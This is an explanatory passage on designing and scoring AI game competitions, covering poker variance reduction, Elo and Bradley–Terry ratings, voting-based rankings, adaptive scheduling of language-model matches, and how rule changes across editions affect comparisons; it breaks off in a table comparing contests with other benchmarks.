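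Mirrored matches, by contrast, reduce the error, because much of the luck of the deal cancels out between the two games. An analysis that treats the two games as unrelated makes the result look less certain than it is. Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, measured the difference in a later, ten-game version of Game Arena. Analysing mirrored games as pairs made the intervals about 12 per cent narrower in a bargaining game and 10 per cent narrower in poker. In poker, that is equivalent to playing 23 per cent more games.

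### Subtracting the luck of the deal

Even with mirrored deals, poker results remain very noisy. In 2015, four professionals played 80,000 hands against the program Claudico over seven days. Claudico lost by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands, which professionals consider a huge margin, yet the result was on the edge of statistical significance. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) cites this match as a reason for a different approach, which estimates how much luck contributed to a player's result in each hand and subtracts that amount.

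Suppose an agent is about to receive one of two equally likely cards. With the good card it wins 6 chips on average, and with the bad card it loses 6. If the agent gets the good card and wins 10 chips, AIVAT subtracts 6 and records a gain of 4. If it gets the bad card and loses 3, AIVAT adds 6 and records a gain of 3. The correction reduces the difference between the two results from 13 chips to 1.

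AIVAT makes two further corrections. It treats the agent's own random choices as luck too, because good poker players bluff at random. It also replaces the hand the agent held with an average over all the hands it could have held, weighted by how likely the agent was to play each one that way. This works because the opponent couldn't see the agent's cards and would have acted the same in every case.

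The corrections need an estimate of what each card or action is worth. A poor estimate removes less luck from the results but doesn't favour either side. AIVAT compares the estimated value of what happened with the average for everything that could have happened, weighted by the true probabilities, so the corrections average zero over many hands.

Burch and colleagues tested the method on a million simulated hands of no-limit hold'em between two copies of the same program. The standard deviation fell from 26.0 chips per hand to 8.1, so an organiser needs about a tenth as many hands for the same certainty. Correcting only for the luck of the cards reduced the standard deviation to 21.3. The benefit depends on how well the value estimates suit the players. In a much smaller poker game, the method removed 99.8 per cent of the standard deviation when both players followed the strategy the estimates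 were based on, but only 48 to 75 per cent when one of them called and raised at random.

According to *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026), the main uses of AIVAT and related methods include the evaluations of the poker programs DeepStack and Pluribus, as well as several Annual Computer Poker Competitions. Such methods are especially valuable when people are playing, because matches can take a long time. The match between Libratus and four professionals took 20 days.

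The full method is hard to use with language models, because the organiser needs to know how likely the agent was to take each action with every hand it might have held. A poker program can supply those probabilities, but the organiser would have to query a language model again for each of hundreds of possible hands. Correcting only for the luck of the cards requires the probabilities of the cards being dealt, which are already known. In the hold'em experiment, that would have reduced the number of hands needed by about a third.

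### Game Arena's 900,000 hands

Game Arena's first large poker contest compared ten models available in February 2026. Each pair played 10,000 deals twice, swapping seats the second time. This made 20,000 hands per pair, 180,000 per model and 900,000 in total.

The models could adapt to each other during each 100-hand session, so the hands within a session were not independent. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues therefore used a bootstrap on whole sessions. They drew sessions at random, allowing repeats, until they had as many as in the original data, and then recalculated the result. They repeated this many times and took the middle 95 per cent of the results as the interval.

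| Model | Big blinds won per 100 hands | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 47 | 40 to 54 |
| o3 | 30 | 22 to 38 |
| Grok 4 | 27 | 15 to 39 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18 | 12 to 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13 | 6 to 20 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 6 | 0 to 12 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −10 | −18 to −2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | −15 | −19 to −11 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | −19 | −27 to −10 |
| GPT-5 mini | −95 | −103 to −87 |

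After 180,000 hands, the leader's result was uncertain by about 7 big blinds per 100 hands either way. That was precise enough to put GPT-5.2 first and GPT-5 mini last, but not to rank o3 against Grok 4. The gap between those two was 2.6 big blinds, and making it statistically clear would take about 30 times as many hands.

### Chips won or matches won

Grok 4 came third by chips, but it won more than half its matches against only three of its nine opponents. It did best against GPT-5 mini, winning 90 per cent of their matches. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues conclude that it won many chips from weak opponents without often beating the others. o3 had a losing match record against only GPT-5.2 and tied with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Ranking the models by how many opponents they beat would therefore have favoured o3 over Grok 4 much more clearly.

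The two measures also disagree at the bottom of the table. GPT-5 mini came last by a wide margin, yet it won 65 per cent of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro Preview and 55 per cent against Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Its losses added an average of 10.5 big blinds per 100 hands to each other model's result, which may have kept the models just above break-even from making a loss.

Chips are the better measure here, because the models were prompted to maximise their expected winnings. A model that risks many small defeats for a few large wins is following that instruction, and a ranking by matches would penalise it. Shadarevian and colleagues scored their generated betting games by chip margin for the same reason. When they refitted their ranking using only wins and losses, the result correlated with the original at 0.77. If a contest is meant to find the model most likely to win a match, the organiser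 should rank by matches and tell the models so. In both cases, the organiser should announce the measure before play starts, so that nobody can pick the one that favours a particular model.

### From wins to ratings

A simple win rate is hard to interpret when agents have faced different opponents. The Bradley–Terry model deals with this by giving each agent a positive strength, γ. The odds of one agent beating another are the ratio of their strengths, so the probability that agent *i* beats agent *j* is

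γ<sub>*i*</sub> / (γ<sub>*i*</sub> + γ<sub>*j*</sub>).

An agent of strength 3 therefore beats an agent of strength 1 in 75 per cent of games. Odds multiply under this model, so if A is a 3-to-1 favourite against B, and B is a 2-to-1 favourite against C, then A is a 6-to-1 favourite against C. The organiser can predict that A will win 86 per cent of games against C even if the two have never played each other.

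Elo ratings express the same strengths on a logarithmic scale, as *R* = 400 log<sub>10</sub> γ. The probability that *i* beats *j* becomes

1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*R<sub>j</sub>* − *R<sub>i</sub>*)/400</sup>).

A lead of 100 points means winning 64 per cent of games, 200 points means 76 per cent and 400 means 91 per cent. Only differences between ratings matter, so organisers can choose any zero point. Game Arena's chess table gives the weakest model a rating of zero.

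To fit the model, an organiser looks for the strengths that make the observed results most probable. If *w<sub>ij</sub>* is the number of times *i* beat *j*, the logarithm of that probability is the sum over all ordered pairs of

*w<sub>ij</sub>* (ln γ<sub>*i*</sub> − ln(γ<sub>*i*</sub> + γ<sub>*j*</sub>)).

At the maximum, the slope with respect to each strength is zero, which leads to

*W<sub>i</sub>* = Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *n<sub>ij</sub>* γ<sub>*i*</sub> / (γ<sub>*i*</sub> + γ<sub>*j*</sub>),

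where *W<sub>i</sub>* is the agent's total number of wins and *n<sub>ij</sub>* is the number of games between *i* and *j*. The right-hand side is the number of wins that the model predicts. The best-fitting strengths therefore give every agent exactly as many predicted wins as it really had. A computer finds them by starting with equal strengths and adjusting them until the two sides match.

Suppose three agents, A, B and C, play 100 games per pair. A wins 135 games in total, B wins 100 and C wins 65. The fitted Elo ratings are 172 for A, 86 for B and 0 for C.

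| Pair | Actual result | Predicted by the fitted ratings |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60–40 | 62.1–37.9 |
| B against C | 60–40 | 62.1–37.9 |
| A against C | 75–25 | 72.9–27.1 |

The predictions are slightly wrong for every pair, but they add up to the right total for each agent. In a full round robin with equal numbers of games, the Bradley–Terry order always matches the order by total wins. The model is more useful when the schedule is uneven or the organiser wants to predict a result.

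Large rating gaps rely heavily on the assumption about chains of odds. In the chess contest of February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro Preview was 1,325 points above DeepSeek V3.2, which implies odds of about 2,000 to 1. The two played only 40 games, too few to measure such odds, so the figure depends largely on their results against the models in between. An agent that never loses would have an infinite rating, so rating software usually includes a small correction that pulls extreme values back. At the top of the same table, Gemini 3 Pro Preview led Gemini 3 Flash Preview by 28 points, which implies an expected win rate of 54 per cent. Confirming a lead of that size head to head would take about 1,200 games.

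On a ladder, where ratings change after every game, the basic Elo system adjusts an agent's rating by a fixed number multiplied by the difference between its actual and expected score. If that number is 32, an agent that was expected to win 76 per cent of the time loses about 24 points for a defeat. The two-player General Video Game AI contest used Glicko-2 for its running rankings. This related system also tracks how uncertain each rating is, and the organisers used that uncertainty to decide which agents should play next (Gaina, Couëtoux and colleagues, 2017, *The 2016 Two-Player GVGAI Competition*). They switched to a round robin for the final. When agents don't change, it also makes sense to fit the ratings to all the games at once, as Game Arena does, because the order of the games shouldn't affect the ratings.

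### When one number doesn't fit

When results are non-transitive, a single rating per agent cannot describe them. Suppose A beats B in 70 of 100 games, B beats C in 70 and C beats A in 70. Each agent has 100 wins from 200 games, so all three get the same rating. These ratings predict an even result for every pairing, although each one goes 70–30. Playing more games would make the ratings more precise but would not improve the predictions.

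In such a field, a duplicate entry can decide the winner. If someone enters an exact copy of B, A has two opponents that it beats easily and wins 170 of 300 games. B and its copy win 150 each, and C wins 130. A moves from a tie to first place, although its play has not changed.

Extra copies of an agent can distort the ratings even when the agents have a clear order. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which A beats B 55 per cent of the time, B beats C 52 per cent and A beats C 90 per cent. With one copy of each agent, the fitted ratings predict that A will beat C in about 78 per cent of games. With ten copies of B, the paper reports that the prediction falls to 63 per cent, because the many close games against B outweigh the lopsided ones between A and C.

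Non-transitive results do not always matter in practice. Shadarevian and colleagues compared their leaderboard of language models with the direct results of the 47 pairs that had met. In 41 pairs, the higher-ranked model had won more chips head to head, and none of the six exceptions was statistically significant. Organisers should make the same check, which requires only the table of results for each pair.

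### Counting votes instead

Lanctot and colleagues propose treating the results as an election. Each game counts as a vote for its winner over its loser. If the agents perform separate tasks instead, each task counts as a ballot that ranks all the agents. Researchers have studied voting methods for centuries and know which ones can guarantee which properties. The table compares four methods that Lanctot and colleagues discuss.

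| Method | How it works | Always picks an agent that beats every other | Copies don't affect the result | Two sets of tasks with the same winner keep it when combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | An agent gets points for each rival it ranks above in each task | No | No | Yes |
| Copeland | An agent gets a point for each rival it beats overall | Yes | No | No |
| Ranked Pairs | Accepts the head-to-head results with the largest margins first and skips any that would complete a cycle | Yes | Yes | No |
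| Maximal lotteries | Gives each agent a share of first place | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The choice of ranking method can change the winner. In one example, agents A, B and C compete in five events, and C finishes ahead of each rival in most of them, but Elo gives A and C the same rating. This can happen if C beats both rivals by 3–2 and A beats B by 4–1, since A and C then have six wins each. C would win under Copeland, Ranked Pairs and maximal lotteries, but would tie with A under Borda.

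No method that names a definite winner can have both the first and the third property in the table. Maximal lotteries avoid this conflict by giving each agent a probability instead. They are based on an imaginary game in which two players each name an agent, and the player whose agent has the better head-to-head record wins the margin between them. The lottery is a Nash equilibrium of this game, meaning a mixture of agents that no opponent can beat on average. An agent that beats all the others gets a probability of 1. In the 70–30 cycle, A, B and C each get a third, since none is best. If someone enters a copy of B, the original and the copy split B's third. To produce a full ranking, Lanctot and colleagues remove the agents that share first place and repeat the calculation for the rest.

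Nash averaging, an earlier method, also rates agents by their results against an equilibrium. Lanctot and colleagues object that it needs scores comparable between tasks, may ignore most tasks, and can change a lot when agents join or leave.

Voting methods have a disadvantage too, because most ignore some information about the size of a win. Chip margins are a large part of what a poker contest measures, so counting each match as one vote would cause the same problem for Grok 4 as ranking by matches. Chance can also create false cycles. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found no cycles among eight models in the full set of 31,472 Werewolf games, but random samples of 1,000 games contained two on average. An organiser who finds a cycle should first check whether it is larger than the sampling error.

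### Rating roles in Werewolf

In Werewolf, a model's overall win rate depends on its own skill, its teammates' skill and the roles it was assigned. To account for this, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues calculated each model's win rate in each role and combined these rates in an imaginary three-player game.

Two players each choose a model, and a third chooses a role. Each of the first two scores its own model's win rate in that role minus the other model's. The third scores the size of the gap between the two win rates, so it scores highest by choosing roles that separate the models. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues then find a correlated equilibrium, a set of probabilities for combinations of models and role from which no player gains by deviating. A model's rating is its average lead in win rate when opponents and roles are drawn from this equilibrium.

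Of the many possible equilibria, the team chose the one that spreads its probabilities most widely, because one that relied on a single role would be sensitive to luck in that role's results. They also gave less weight to roles whose results were uncertain.

Elo, Copeland and Ranked Pairs, which are simpler methods, put the contest's eight models, all available in February 2026, in the same order as these ratings. Over so many games, the luck of the roles had largely evened out. The breakdown by role was more informative. It showed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning did poorly as the Seer, who has to share secret knowledge without attracting suspicion. With fewer games, uneven roles would matter more, but there would also be less data for estimating each model's skill in each role.

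### Spending games where they are needed

In the February contests, every pair of models played the same number of games, even if one almost always won. Plomecka and colleagues replaced this with an adaptive scheduler, used it on 39 models and ten games, and reported it in November 2026.

For each game, the scheduler regularly fits a Bradley–Terry model to the results so far. It then calculates how confident it can be about which model in each pair is better:

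*q* = Φ(|*d*| / *s*),

where *d* is the estimated difference in strength, *s* is its standard error and Φ converts the result into a probability. This confidence starts at 0.5 for a pair with no results and approaches 1 as the evidence grows. Results against other opponents count too, because they also help locate each model on the scale.

Each pair starts with a target number of games. The target stays the same until the confidence *q* passes 0.95 and then shrinks by a fraction *x*³, where *x* = (*q* − 0.95) / 0.05. If the target is 100 games and *q* is 0.98, for example, *x* is 0.6 and the new target is 78. If the pair has already played 60 games, the scheduler requests 18 more. If *q* were 0.99, the target would be 48 and the pair would stop. If later results reduce the confidence, the target rises and play resumes.

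The scheduler played 147,015 games, counting each 100-hand poker session as one, which was 61.7 per cent fewer than the 384,200 in a full schedule. This cut the cost from about $3.81 million to $1.44 million. Pairs of agents within 40 Elo points of each other played almost 96 per cent of their allotted games, while those at least 500 points apart played about 16 per cent.

The overall saving is slightly uncertain because of an error in two team games. The scheduler counted each of their results four times, which overstated the confidence in the results and made it stop too soon. The saving across the other eight games was 61.9 per cent. Even with no saving in the two team games, the overall saving would have been 53.3 per cent.

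To test whether the ranking stays accurate with fewer games, Plomecka and colleagues replayed the scheduler on an earlier chess tournament in which all 18 models had played a full schedule of 6,120 games. The scheduler used 1,462 games on average and put 98.9 per cent of pairs of models in the same order as the full tournament, compared with 97.9 per cent when the same number of games was spread evenly over all pairs. It also found the same top five in all 200 trials, while the even spread did so in 54.5 per cent.

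It was no better at estimating the size of the gaps, though, with a typical error of 36 Elo points compared with 34 for even spreading. It also put the tournament's second-placed model first in 77.5 per cent of trials, compared with 47 per cent for even spreading. Only 6.7 Elo points separated the top two in the full tournament, so their true order was unclear.

Stopping as soon as a result looks clear can also make an organiser overconfident, because a lucky run may end the comparison early. Plomecka and colleagues therefore describe *q* as a signal for scheduling rather than an exact probability. In their simulations, only 0.13 per cent of pairs with a confidence above 0.95 were in the wrong order. But those simulations assumed that the Bradley–Terry model was correct, so they don't show how well the scheduler would work for agents whose results are strongly non-transitive.

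### Combining unequal games

Results from different games are hard to add together. A chip in poker has no obvious equivalent in chess, and one game may have many more results than another. The 2016 General Video Game AI contest handled this with Formula 1's points system. The best agent in each game received 25 points, the next 18, then 15, 12 and so on, and the organisers added up each agent's points across games. This puts all games on the same scale, but a lead of one percentage point in win rate can earn as many points as a lead of fifty. Gaina and colleagues acknowledge that a difference in total points may not be statistically significant.

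Plomecka and colleagues built a unified leaderboard for Game Arena by converting every result into a win, draw or loss and fitting one Bradley–Terry model to all ten games. If a game has *N* results, each gets a weight of 1/*N*, so every game has the same total weight. Without the weights, the 29,932 poker sessions would count 3.4 times as much as the 8,838 chess games.

Even with equal weights, the organiser's choice of games has a lot of influence on the ranking. Five of the ten games are board games in which both players see everything, so this type gets half the total weight. When Plomecka and colleagues weighted each category of game equally instead, GPT-5.5 overtook GPT-6 Astra for fourth place. Converting poker sessions into wins and losses discards the chip margins, so the unified leaderboard would give a player like Grok 4 no extra credit for its largest wins.

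The ranking was fairly stable otherwise. As of November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led with a rating of 424, ahead of Gemini 4 Argon on 361, Claude Fable 5.2 on 356 and GPT-6 Astra on 313. These remained the top four under six of the seven methods the team tried for combining the games, and also when the team left out any one game. Models in the middle of the table had closer ratings and moved by up to five places.

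Adaptive scheduling can also affect the combined ratings. A model's strength varies from game to game, so no single rating fits all its results, and the best-fitting one depends on which opponents it has played most. In simulations, Plomecka and colleagues removed each model and let the scheduler test it again as a newcomer. The top three models ended 61 to 71 points below their original ratings because the scheduler mostly matched them with opponents of similar rating.

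A single rating can also hide large differences between games. When the leaderboard had 23 models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had almost equal ratings of 247 and 243. But Sol won all eight of their chess games, while Opus won 14 of 18 games of Lines of Action, in which players try to join up their pieces, and drew another. Gemini 4 Carbon came first in six of the nine games it played and second in two, but finished last of 39 in Dots and Boxes, where players draw lines to complete squares. Someone choosing a model for a particular kind of task would learn more from the separate rankings, which Plomecka and colleagues also publish.

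## Changing the rules between editions

A ranking shows which agent was best in one edition, so organisers have to compare editions to find out whether agents improve over the years. This is simplest when the rules stay the same, but unchanged rules reward entrants for refining one solution. Perez-Liebana and colleagues describe this happening in the Simulated Car Racing Competition, which ran for more than five years. The submitted drivers got faster, but they contained more and more engineering specific to that game and arguably less general AI.

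New rules make old solutions less useful, but they also make old results hard to compare with new ones. The position paper *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators should choose robustness over reproducibility when they can't have both, and that the field should repeat a procedure with new tasks instead of reusing a fixed test.

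Some games stay useful for a long time without new rules. Gomocup (2025) was the 26th tournament for programs that play gomoku, or five in a row, and several programs returned with redesigned neural networks. A column in *Computational Intelligence* (2017) reported that each year's StarCraft winners generally outperformed their predecessors but were still far weaker than the best human players. Small games can stop being useful much sooner. In *Legends of Code & Magic (CC05)*, a feedback thread on the 2018 CodinGame contest, one entrant complained that four weeks was too long because ClosetAI had "pretty much solved the game" in the first week. Spector and Truell warn that few things ruin a competition more thoroughly than a simple strategy that beats all others.

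### Why competitions fade

In *How to Run a Successful Game-Based AI Competition*, which he calls a self-help paper for organisers, Togelius (2016) examined how several recent contests had fared. In a blog post introducing the paper, he writes that researchers more often study a game first and tune a program to it than build an AI and then test it on the game, so a win may teach us little about AI in general. He wants contests that are easy to enter but scientifically meaningful, and published accounts that give organisers and entrants proper credit.

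Togelius had run several contests himself, including one based on an open-source copy of *Super Mario Bros.* *The Mario AI Championship 2009–2012* (Togelius, Shaker and colleagues, 2013) describes how this contest was solved, revived and then neglected. In 2009, agents had to get as far as possible through 40 generated levels. Robin Baumgarten's agent used A*, a standard algorithm for finding the shortest path, and cleared them all. None of the learning agents came close. A video of Baumgarten's agent drew about a million views, which publicised the contest but also put off some competitors, who thought they could never beat his agent.

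For 2010, the organisers added dead ends to the levels. An agent at a fork could no longer tell which path was a dead end, and plain A* had too many possible routes to search in time. Agents that relied only on search did worse, and none of the nine entries cleared every level. The winner, REALM, combined A* with rules of behaviour that an evolutionary algorithm had produced beforehand. The cause of the drop is fairly clear, because the organisers had changed one feature that they knew the existing agents couldn't handle.

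Entries still declined, and in 2011 and 2012 this track attracted fewer than the five that the organisers required for an official result. Researchers kept publishing papers that used the software, so the game itself was still attractive. Togelius and colleagues mainly blame their own record-keeping. People were unsure which version and settings each event had used, and had trouble finding the results and the earlier agents. REALM kept its title largely because newer agents never faced it.

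Based on this experience, they advise that a contest should have one official source of information, and that organisers should publish the exact code for each event along with the entries. They also say the software should be fast, open and easy to start with. Their own target was for anyone who knew Java to have an agent running within five minutes.

The QMUL Game AI Group adds that many contests were solved within a year or two, and advises organisers to plan from the start how the challenge will get harder. It also advises them to persist, since the Minecraft settlement contest took three years to become popular.

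### Legends of Code and Magic from 2018 to 2022

Kowalski and Miernik changed their game twice. Version 1.0, used on CodinGame in 2018, had a single board with six places. Version 1.2 split it into two lanes of three. A creature with *guard* then protected only its own lane, and one with *lethal* had fewer targets. Programs for the old version no longer worked, but in a forum post, *LOCM 1.2 Competition announcement and results*, the organisers told CodinGame players that a week was enough to "slightly rewrite" a one-lane program.

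The table lists the academic contests, leaving out the organisers' baselines.

| Contest | Version | New agents | Older agents kept | Winner and method | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First of 2019 | 1.2 | 6 | 0 | Coac, search | 94.2% |
| Second of 2019 | 1.2 | 3 | 6 | Coac, search | 89.9% |
| First of 2020 | 1.2 | 2 | 9, one of them updated | Coac, search | 86.1% |
| Second of 2020 | 1.2 | 1 | 3 | Chad, search | 80.0% |
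| 2021 | 1.2 | 5, including two versions of one agent | 4 | DrainPowerAggressive, search | 78.7% |
| 2022 | 1.5 | 6 | 0 | ByteRL, neural network | 84.4% |

Agents that used search won all five contests on version 1.2. The best players of 2018 had also used search, so splitting the board didn't change which kind of agent did well. It didn't improve the draft either, since Coac won by using a fixed ranking of cards.

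Version 1.5 was a much larger change, and none of the earlier agents could play it. It replaced the draft with deck construction from newly generated cards and introduced an area ability, which can extend an item's effect to one whole lane or both. It also simplified the rule that gives extra cards to a player who is losing health.

These contests offer only weak evidence that new rules attract entrants. If DrainPower's two versions are counted as one, the number of new agents fell from nine in 2019 to three in 2020, then rose to four in 2021 and six in 2022. The increase in 2021 came without a rule change.

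### Whether the new rules favoured neural networks

The four entries that used neural networks in 2022 finished first, second, third and fifth. The version of ByteRL trained for the old rules had an even larger lead over the 2021 agents, so the new rules were probably not what ended the advantage of search.

| Rules | Opponents | ByteRL's win rate | Runner-up's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1.5 | The other 2022 entries | 84.4% | 75.0% |
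| Version 1.2 | The 2021 agents | 94.6% | 73.6% |

Search had kept winning under the old rules at least partly because nobody had entered a neural network this strong. Among earlier entries that used neural networks, ReinforcedGreediness used them only for the draft and never finished higher than third, and Ag2O came eighth of eleven in 2021.

ByteRL faced different opponents under the old and new rules, so its larger lead on version 1.2 doesn't mean that the old rules suited it better. In 2022 its closest rival was another neural network, NeteaseOPD, which won 37 per cent of its games against ByteRL, according to Xi and colleagues. Under the old rules, ByteRL's closest rivals all relied on search.

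An experiment by Xi and colleagues helps explain ByteRL's strength. On version 1.2, they trained an agent that learned the battle with a neural network but built its decks with an evolutionary algorithm. It beat DrainPower, one of the best search agents, in 64.7 per cent of games. An agent that learned both phases together beat DrainPower in 81 per cent, so learning to build decks at the same time helped further.

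Computing power probably mattered as well. The version 1.2 agent trained for three days on one graphics processor and 600 ordinary processor cores, then for six days on eight times as much hardware. The 2022 entry used 24 graphics processors and 14,400 cores for about three days.

The rule change may still have affected who entered and what kind of agent they submitted. Everyone had to start again, so search programs that people had been improving for years lost their head start. Only one search agent, Zylo, entered in 2022, and it won 38.6 per cent of its games. Nobody adapted Coac or DrainPower to the new version, so the results don't show how well a strong search agent would have done. An organiser could find out by converting one of them and entering it as a reference.

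The older rules also let researchers measure progress in a way the new ones don't. In Xi and colleagues' tests, DrainPowerAggressive won 63 per cent of its games against Coac, a lead of about 90 Elo points. ByteRL won 84.6 per cent against DrainPowerAggressive, a lead of about 300. The best agent therefore improved far more in 2022 than it had between the first and last contests on version 1.2. The results of the 2022 contest alone could not have shown this, because none of the older agents played in it.

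### How much to change at a time

Some contests change the whole game. CodeCup uses a different game every year, according to the list *game AI competitions*, and so does the Tsinghua University programming contest. Entrants can't keep improving an old program, so these contests test how well people can write an agent for an unfamiliar game within a few weeks or months. They can't show whether this year's winner is better than last year's. The old games can still be useful later, as the Tsinghua games were in AAArena.

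Other contests make small changes. The first Tales of Tribute contest, in 2023, had six suits of cards. According to the competition's archive page, the 2024 edition added a seventh and adjusted some cards to match the commercial game. Adam Ciężkowski and Artur Krzyżyński won both editions. Kowalski and colleagues planned to keep following the commercial game so that the challenge would grow slightly each year as entrants gained experience.

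In 2026, the organisers instead kept exactly the same cards as in 2025, to allow a fair comparison with the previous champions. Because the previous year's code is public, an entrant could have resubmitted somebody else's winning agent with a few adjustments. To be eligible for a prize, an entry therefore had to differ substantially from other people's 2025 entries. Changing the game every other year seems a good compromise for a small contest, because every second edition then measures progress directly.

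An organiser can also divide a contest into tracks and revise one without changing the others. The VGC AI Competition, whose fourth edition ran in 2026, has separate tracks for playing with a given team, building a team and balancing the game. According to the IEEE Conference on Games, the team-building track now also accounts for the metagame, meaning the teams and strategies popular among opponents.

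Changing who may enter can break continuity even if the game stays the same. The Intelligent Computer Entertainment Lab's *Fighting Game AI Competition* ran as one contest from 2013 to 2021 and has had yearly variants since. The 2026 variant accepts only language models of up to seven billion parameters, so a traditional program that won an earlier edition can't enter.

TPTP's *Competition Organization*, a guide from the organisers of a long-running contest for theorem-proving programs, recommends small rule changes because they lead to small changes in the programs. Entrants need time to respond to any change, and the contest's organisers publish each design about five months ahead. The first AI Driving Olympics, a contest for small robot cars, changed its scoring too often and too close to the end, as its organisers admit in *The AI Driving Olympics at NeurIPS 2018* (2019). They had reason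 to change it, since one early measure rewarded speed without checking progress along the road, and a car could score highly by spinning in circles. A trial round with a few baselines might have exposed this flaw before entrants started work.

Entrants can also help decide how the rules change. *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* (2019) describes a competition in which the participants in each league elect a committee that updates the rules every year. Participants know best which problems have become too easy, but they may be reluctant to make their own programs obsolete, so it would help to have some committee members who aren't competing.

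### Leaderboards without editions

A permanent leaderboard has no editions, so newcomers can join at any time. All three versions of Legends of Code and Magic are still available on CodinGame as permanent leaderboards, where anyone can test a program against those already listed.

Leaderboards for language models are also harder to maintain because the organiser usually calls a model on its provider's machines and can't keep a copy. Once the provider withdraws the model, the organiser can compare it with newcomers only through opponents that both have faced. Suppose a withdrawn model was 100 Elo points weaker than model B, and a newcomer is 150 points stronger than B. The newcomer then appears to be 250 points stronger than the withdrawn model. If each comparison has a standard error of 30 points and the errors are independent, the standard error of the 250-point difference is about 42 points.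 With a chain of four such comparisons, it would be 60.

This calculation also assumes that B hasn't changed and that strength against one opponent predicts strength against another. The second assumption fails when results are non-transitive. Models with downloadable weights make good permanent opponents because the organiser can store them. Traditional programs such as Stockfish do too, if the organiser records the version and settings and weakens the program enough that it loses some games.

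### Keeping old results usable

The simplest way to connect two editions is to let old agents play again. *AI Evaluation* (2014) proposed this, along with Elo ratings, for the General Game Playing competition so that more agents would take part and successive contests would overlap. Kowalski and Miernik automatically resubmitted past agents in most of their contests on version 1.2. Without them, the second contest of 2019 would have had only three entries and two baselines. Baselines alone are a poor link between editions because their win rates depend on which other agents enter, and strong agents beat them almost every time.

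A past winner is more informative. ANAC, a competition for programs that negotiate, included the 2024 winner in its 2025 results without ranking it. The 2024 winner scored 1.0915, and the new winner scored 1.0896. The gap is small enough that it may be due to chance, but there was clearly no large improvement at the top, which a table of only the new entries would not have shown.

If the rules have to change, the organiser can still run the old version as a side contest, as Kowalski and Miernik did for ByteRL. They recommend extending a game in ways that let earlier agents keep playing, although neither of their own changes did so. They could, for example, have generated new cards but kept the draft and the message format. Agents that relied on a list of known cards would have drafted badly, but one that rated cards with a formula, such as OneLaneIsEnough, could probably have kept playing.

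Agents can play again only if someone has kept them working. Kowalski and Miernik advise organisers to publish the contest code, all its settings, the software each agent needs, the raw results and the scripts that summarise them. The Tales of Tribute organisers name the exact version of the commercial game that each edition follows. They also supply a file that recreates the competition's software environment and, for 2024, the commands to rerun the whole contest.

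ByteRL's run on the old rules shows how well such an archive can work. The organisers replayed the 2021 contest with ByteRL added, so each old agent's new average can be predicted from its 2021 win rate and its results against ByteRL. For ten of the eleven old agents, including the baselines, the prediction is within two percentage points of the actual figure. The exception is Ag2O, which won 17.9 per cent of its games instead of the predicted 24.8. Ag2O uses a neural network, so a slower machine or a different software library could be the reason. Organisers who rerun old agents should make this check before concluding from a lower score that the competition has got stronger.

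Archived agents also let researchers reinterpret old results. Chad finished ahead of Coac in the second contest of 2020. Xi and colleagues later used the archived agents to publish results for every pair, which reproduce both agents' averages almost exactly. In these results, Coac beat Chad in 56 per cent of their games. Chad came first because it won 98 per cent of its games against ReinforcedGreediness, while Coac won only 66 per cent. Without that opponent, Coac would have had the higher average, 76.9 to 75.5.

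### Participation and documentation

A 24-hour CodinGame event for Legends of Code and Magic drew 742 participants, and a month-long one soon after received 2,174 submissions. The six academic contests together produced 22 different agents, about a hundredth of the month-long event's total. After the first academic contest, the organisers blamed poor advertising for the low number of entries. Holding two contests a year in 2019 and 2020 may also have divided a small group of entrants between them.

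The larger event's research value did not grow in proportion to its size. Kowalski and Miernik found that most CodinGame players wrote highly optimised versions of well-known methods. The site's moderators and players strongly discourage anyone from publishing a complete program, so nobody could rerun the 2018 agents or study how they worked, but many players explained their ideas on the forum. Kowalski and Miernik therefore suggest using CodinGame as an incubator, where a large crowd quickly finds a new game's weaknesses before the academic contest begins.

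They also argue that every AI competition should require documentation, and that ideally each agent would lead to a paper. Documentation lets later entrants build on an agent, and it can also make a failure useful. For example, readers would learn little from ProphetCoac's second place if they didn't know that it was a modified Coac.

Strict requirements may keep people away, however. The QMUL Game AI Group warns that requiring a formatted four-page paper can scare off entrants, and that some fear organisers will steal their code. It suggests making code sharing optional and letting entrants choose the form of the write-up. Kowalski and Miernik's own contest relaxed its rules in 2019, when the organisers told CodinGame players that they didn't have to release their code and that a short description was enough. The Tales of Tribute contest accepts a few slides or a short note, but entrants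 must agree to have their code published.

Researchers can use an agent's published code to test explanations for its results. NeteaseOPD, the runner-up in 2022, combined its neural networks with a hand-written rule for finding wins within the current turn. Xi and colleagues removed the rule, reran the contest and found that NeteaseOPD's average win rate fell by only 2 per cent, so the rule contributed little to its second place.

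## How these contests compare with benchmarks in other AI fields

Organisers in other AI fields face many of the same decisions but often choose differently. Researchers also commonly compare AI systems by giving them a fixed set of questions, holding data-science competitions with private test data, training them on single-player video games, or asking the public to vote on chatbots' answers.

| Practice | What is hidden | Who runs the test | Scale | What can leak | How it wears out |
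|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game contest | Opponents, and sometimes decks or whole games | The organiser | Relative to opponents | Card lists, replays, opponents' habits | One strategy dominates, or play becomes nearly perfect |
| Fixed question set | At best the answers | Usually each developer | Share of questions solved | Questions and answers in training data | Mostly faulty questions are left to solve |
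| Data-science competition | Answers to the test data | The organiser | Accuracy on that data | Clues in the data, repeated trial scores | It usually runs once |
| Single-player games | Nothing in Atari, most levels in Procgen | Each research group | Points, often compared with a person's | The exact levels | Agents pass the human reference in every game |
| Vote arena | Which model wrote which answer | The organiser, with the public as judges | Relative to other models | Typical requests, voters' tastes | Voters can hardly tell the leaders apart |

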